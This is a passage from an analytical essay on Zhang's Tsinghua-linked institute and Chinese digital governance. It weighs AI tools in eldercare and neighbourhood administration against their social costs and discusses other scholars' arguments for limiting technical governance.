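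The choice of outcomes matters as much, because sensors might bring help sooner after a fall while leaving people lonelier. Zhang Xuan reports that workers visited homes less often in some communities that tried "AI grid workers", software that takes over part of a neighbourhood officer's job. Zhang Xuan adds that a fluent assistant on a screen cannot replace a neighbour who knocks on the door. Such a scheme would look like a success if an experiment measured only emergency response times, so the experiment should count home visits too.

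### Studying risk while promoting technology

Su's team divides the governance of an intelligent society into two kinds of work. The first uses AI as a tool of government, for instance to direct traffic or sort complaints, and the second governs AI itself. Zhang's early writing was mostly of the second kind, while the institute's documented projects lean towards the first.

The two can conflict. In 2007 Zhang described a circle in which people respond to the damage done by technology with more technology. Eldercare could easily follow the same pattern if a district installs sensors, cuts back on visits, and then buys a companion app for older residents who have become lonelier. Zhang is well placed to notice this, but his institute now has partners who would supply the app.

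His position can reasonably be defended. Chinese local governments will buy these systems whatever philosophers think, and someone who helps design a trial can ask for a human contact or a right of appeal before the contract is signed. Outside critics usually get involved after the system is running. Zhang's 2019 call for discussion to restrain technical reasoning would have the most effect at the design stage. But this defence holds only if the institute can recommend against a project and sometimes does. The coverage of the forum mentions no such case, though an article about a celebration would be unlikely to include one.

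Other philosophers of technology have been more explicit than Zhang about the limits of digital governance. Liu Yongmou and Tan Taicheng (2023), in *数字治理的认知重构与行动导向*, accept that digital tools make government more efficient, but treat digital governance as a joint product of technology and public power. They argue for "limited" technical governance, which restrains the habit of treating every problem as a calculation and balances governance against people's resistance to it. They see some resistance as part of a healthy system, so a low rate of complaints might be a bad sign. Zhang's two adjectives are consistent with this position, but he could use them without holding it.

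Other speakers named most of the specific dangers raised at the forum. Besides Gong's warning about privacy, Wang Yongjie of the Shanghai Party school listed deepfakes, face processing without consent and biased algorithms, and called for better law. Zhang's reported remarks were about the promise of digital governance and the spirit in which officials should pursue it. That may reflect his role as host or a reporter's choice of quotations, and one speech is weak evidence that he has stopped worrying about risk. Tsinghua's staff list still includes risk and disaster research among his fields.

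Little public information is available for 2026. Zhang gave the management committee a work plan for the year, but the coverage does not describe its contents. The December 2025 forum remains the fullest public account of his institute's work.
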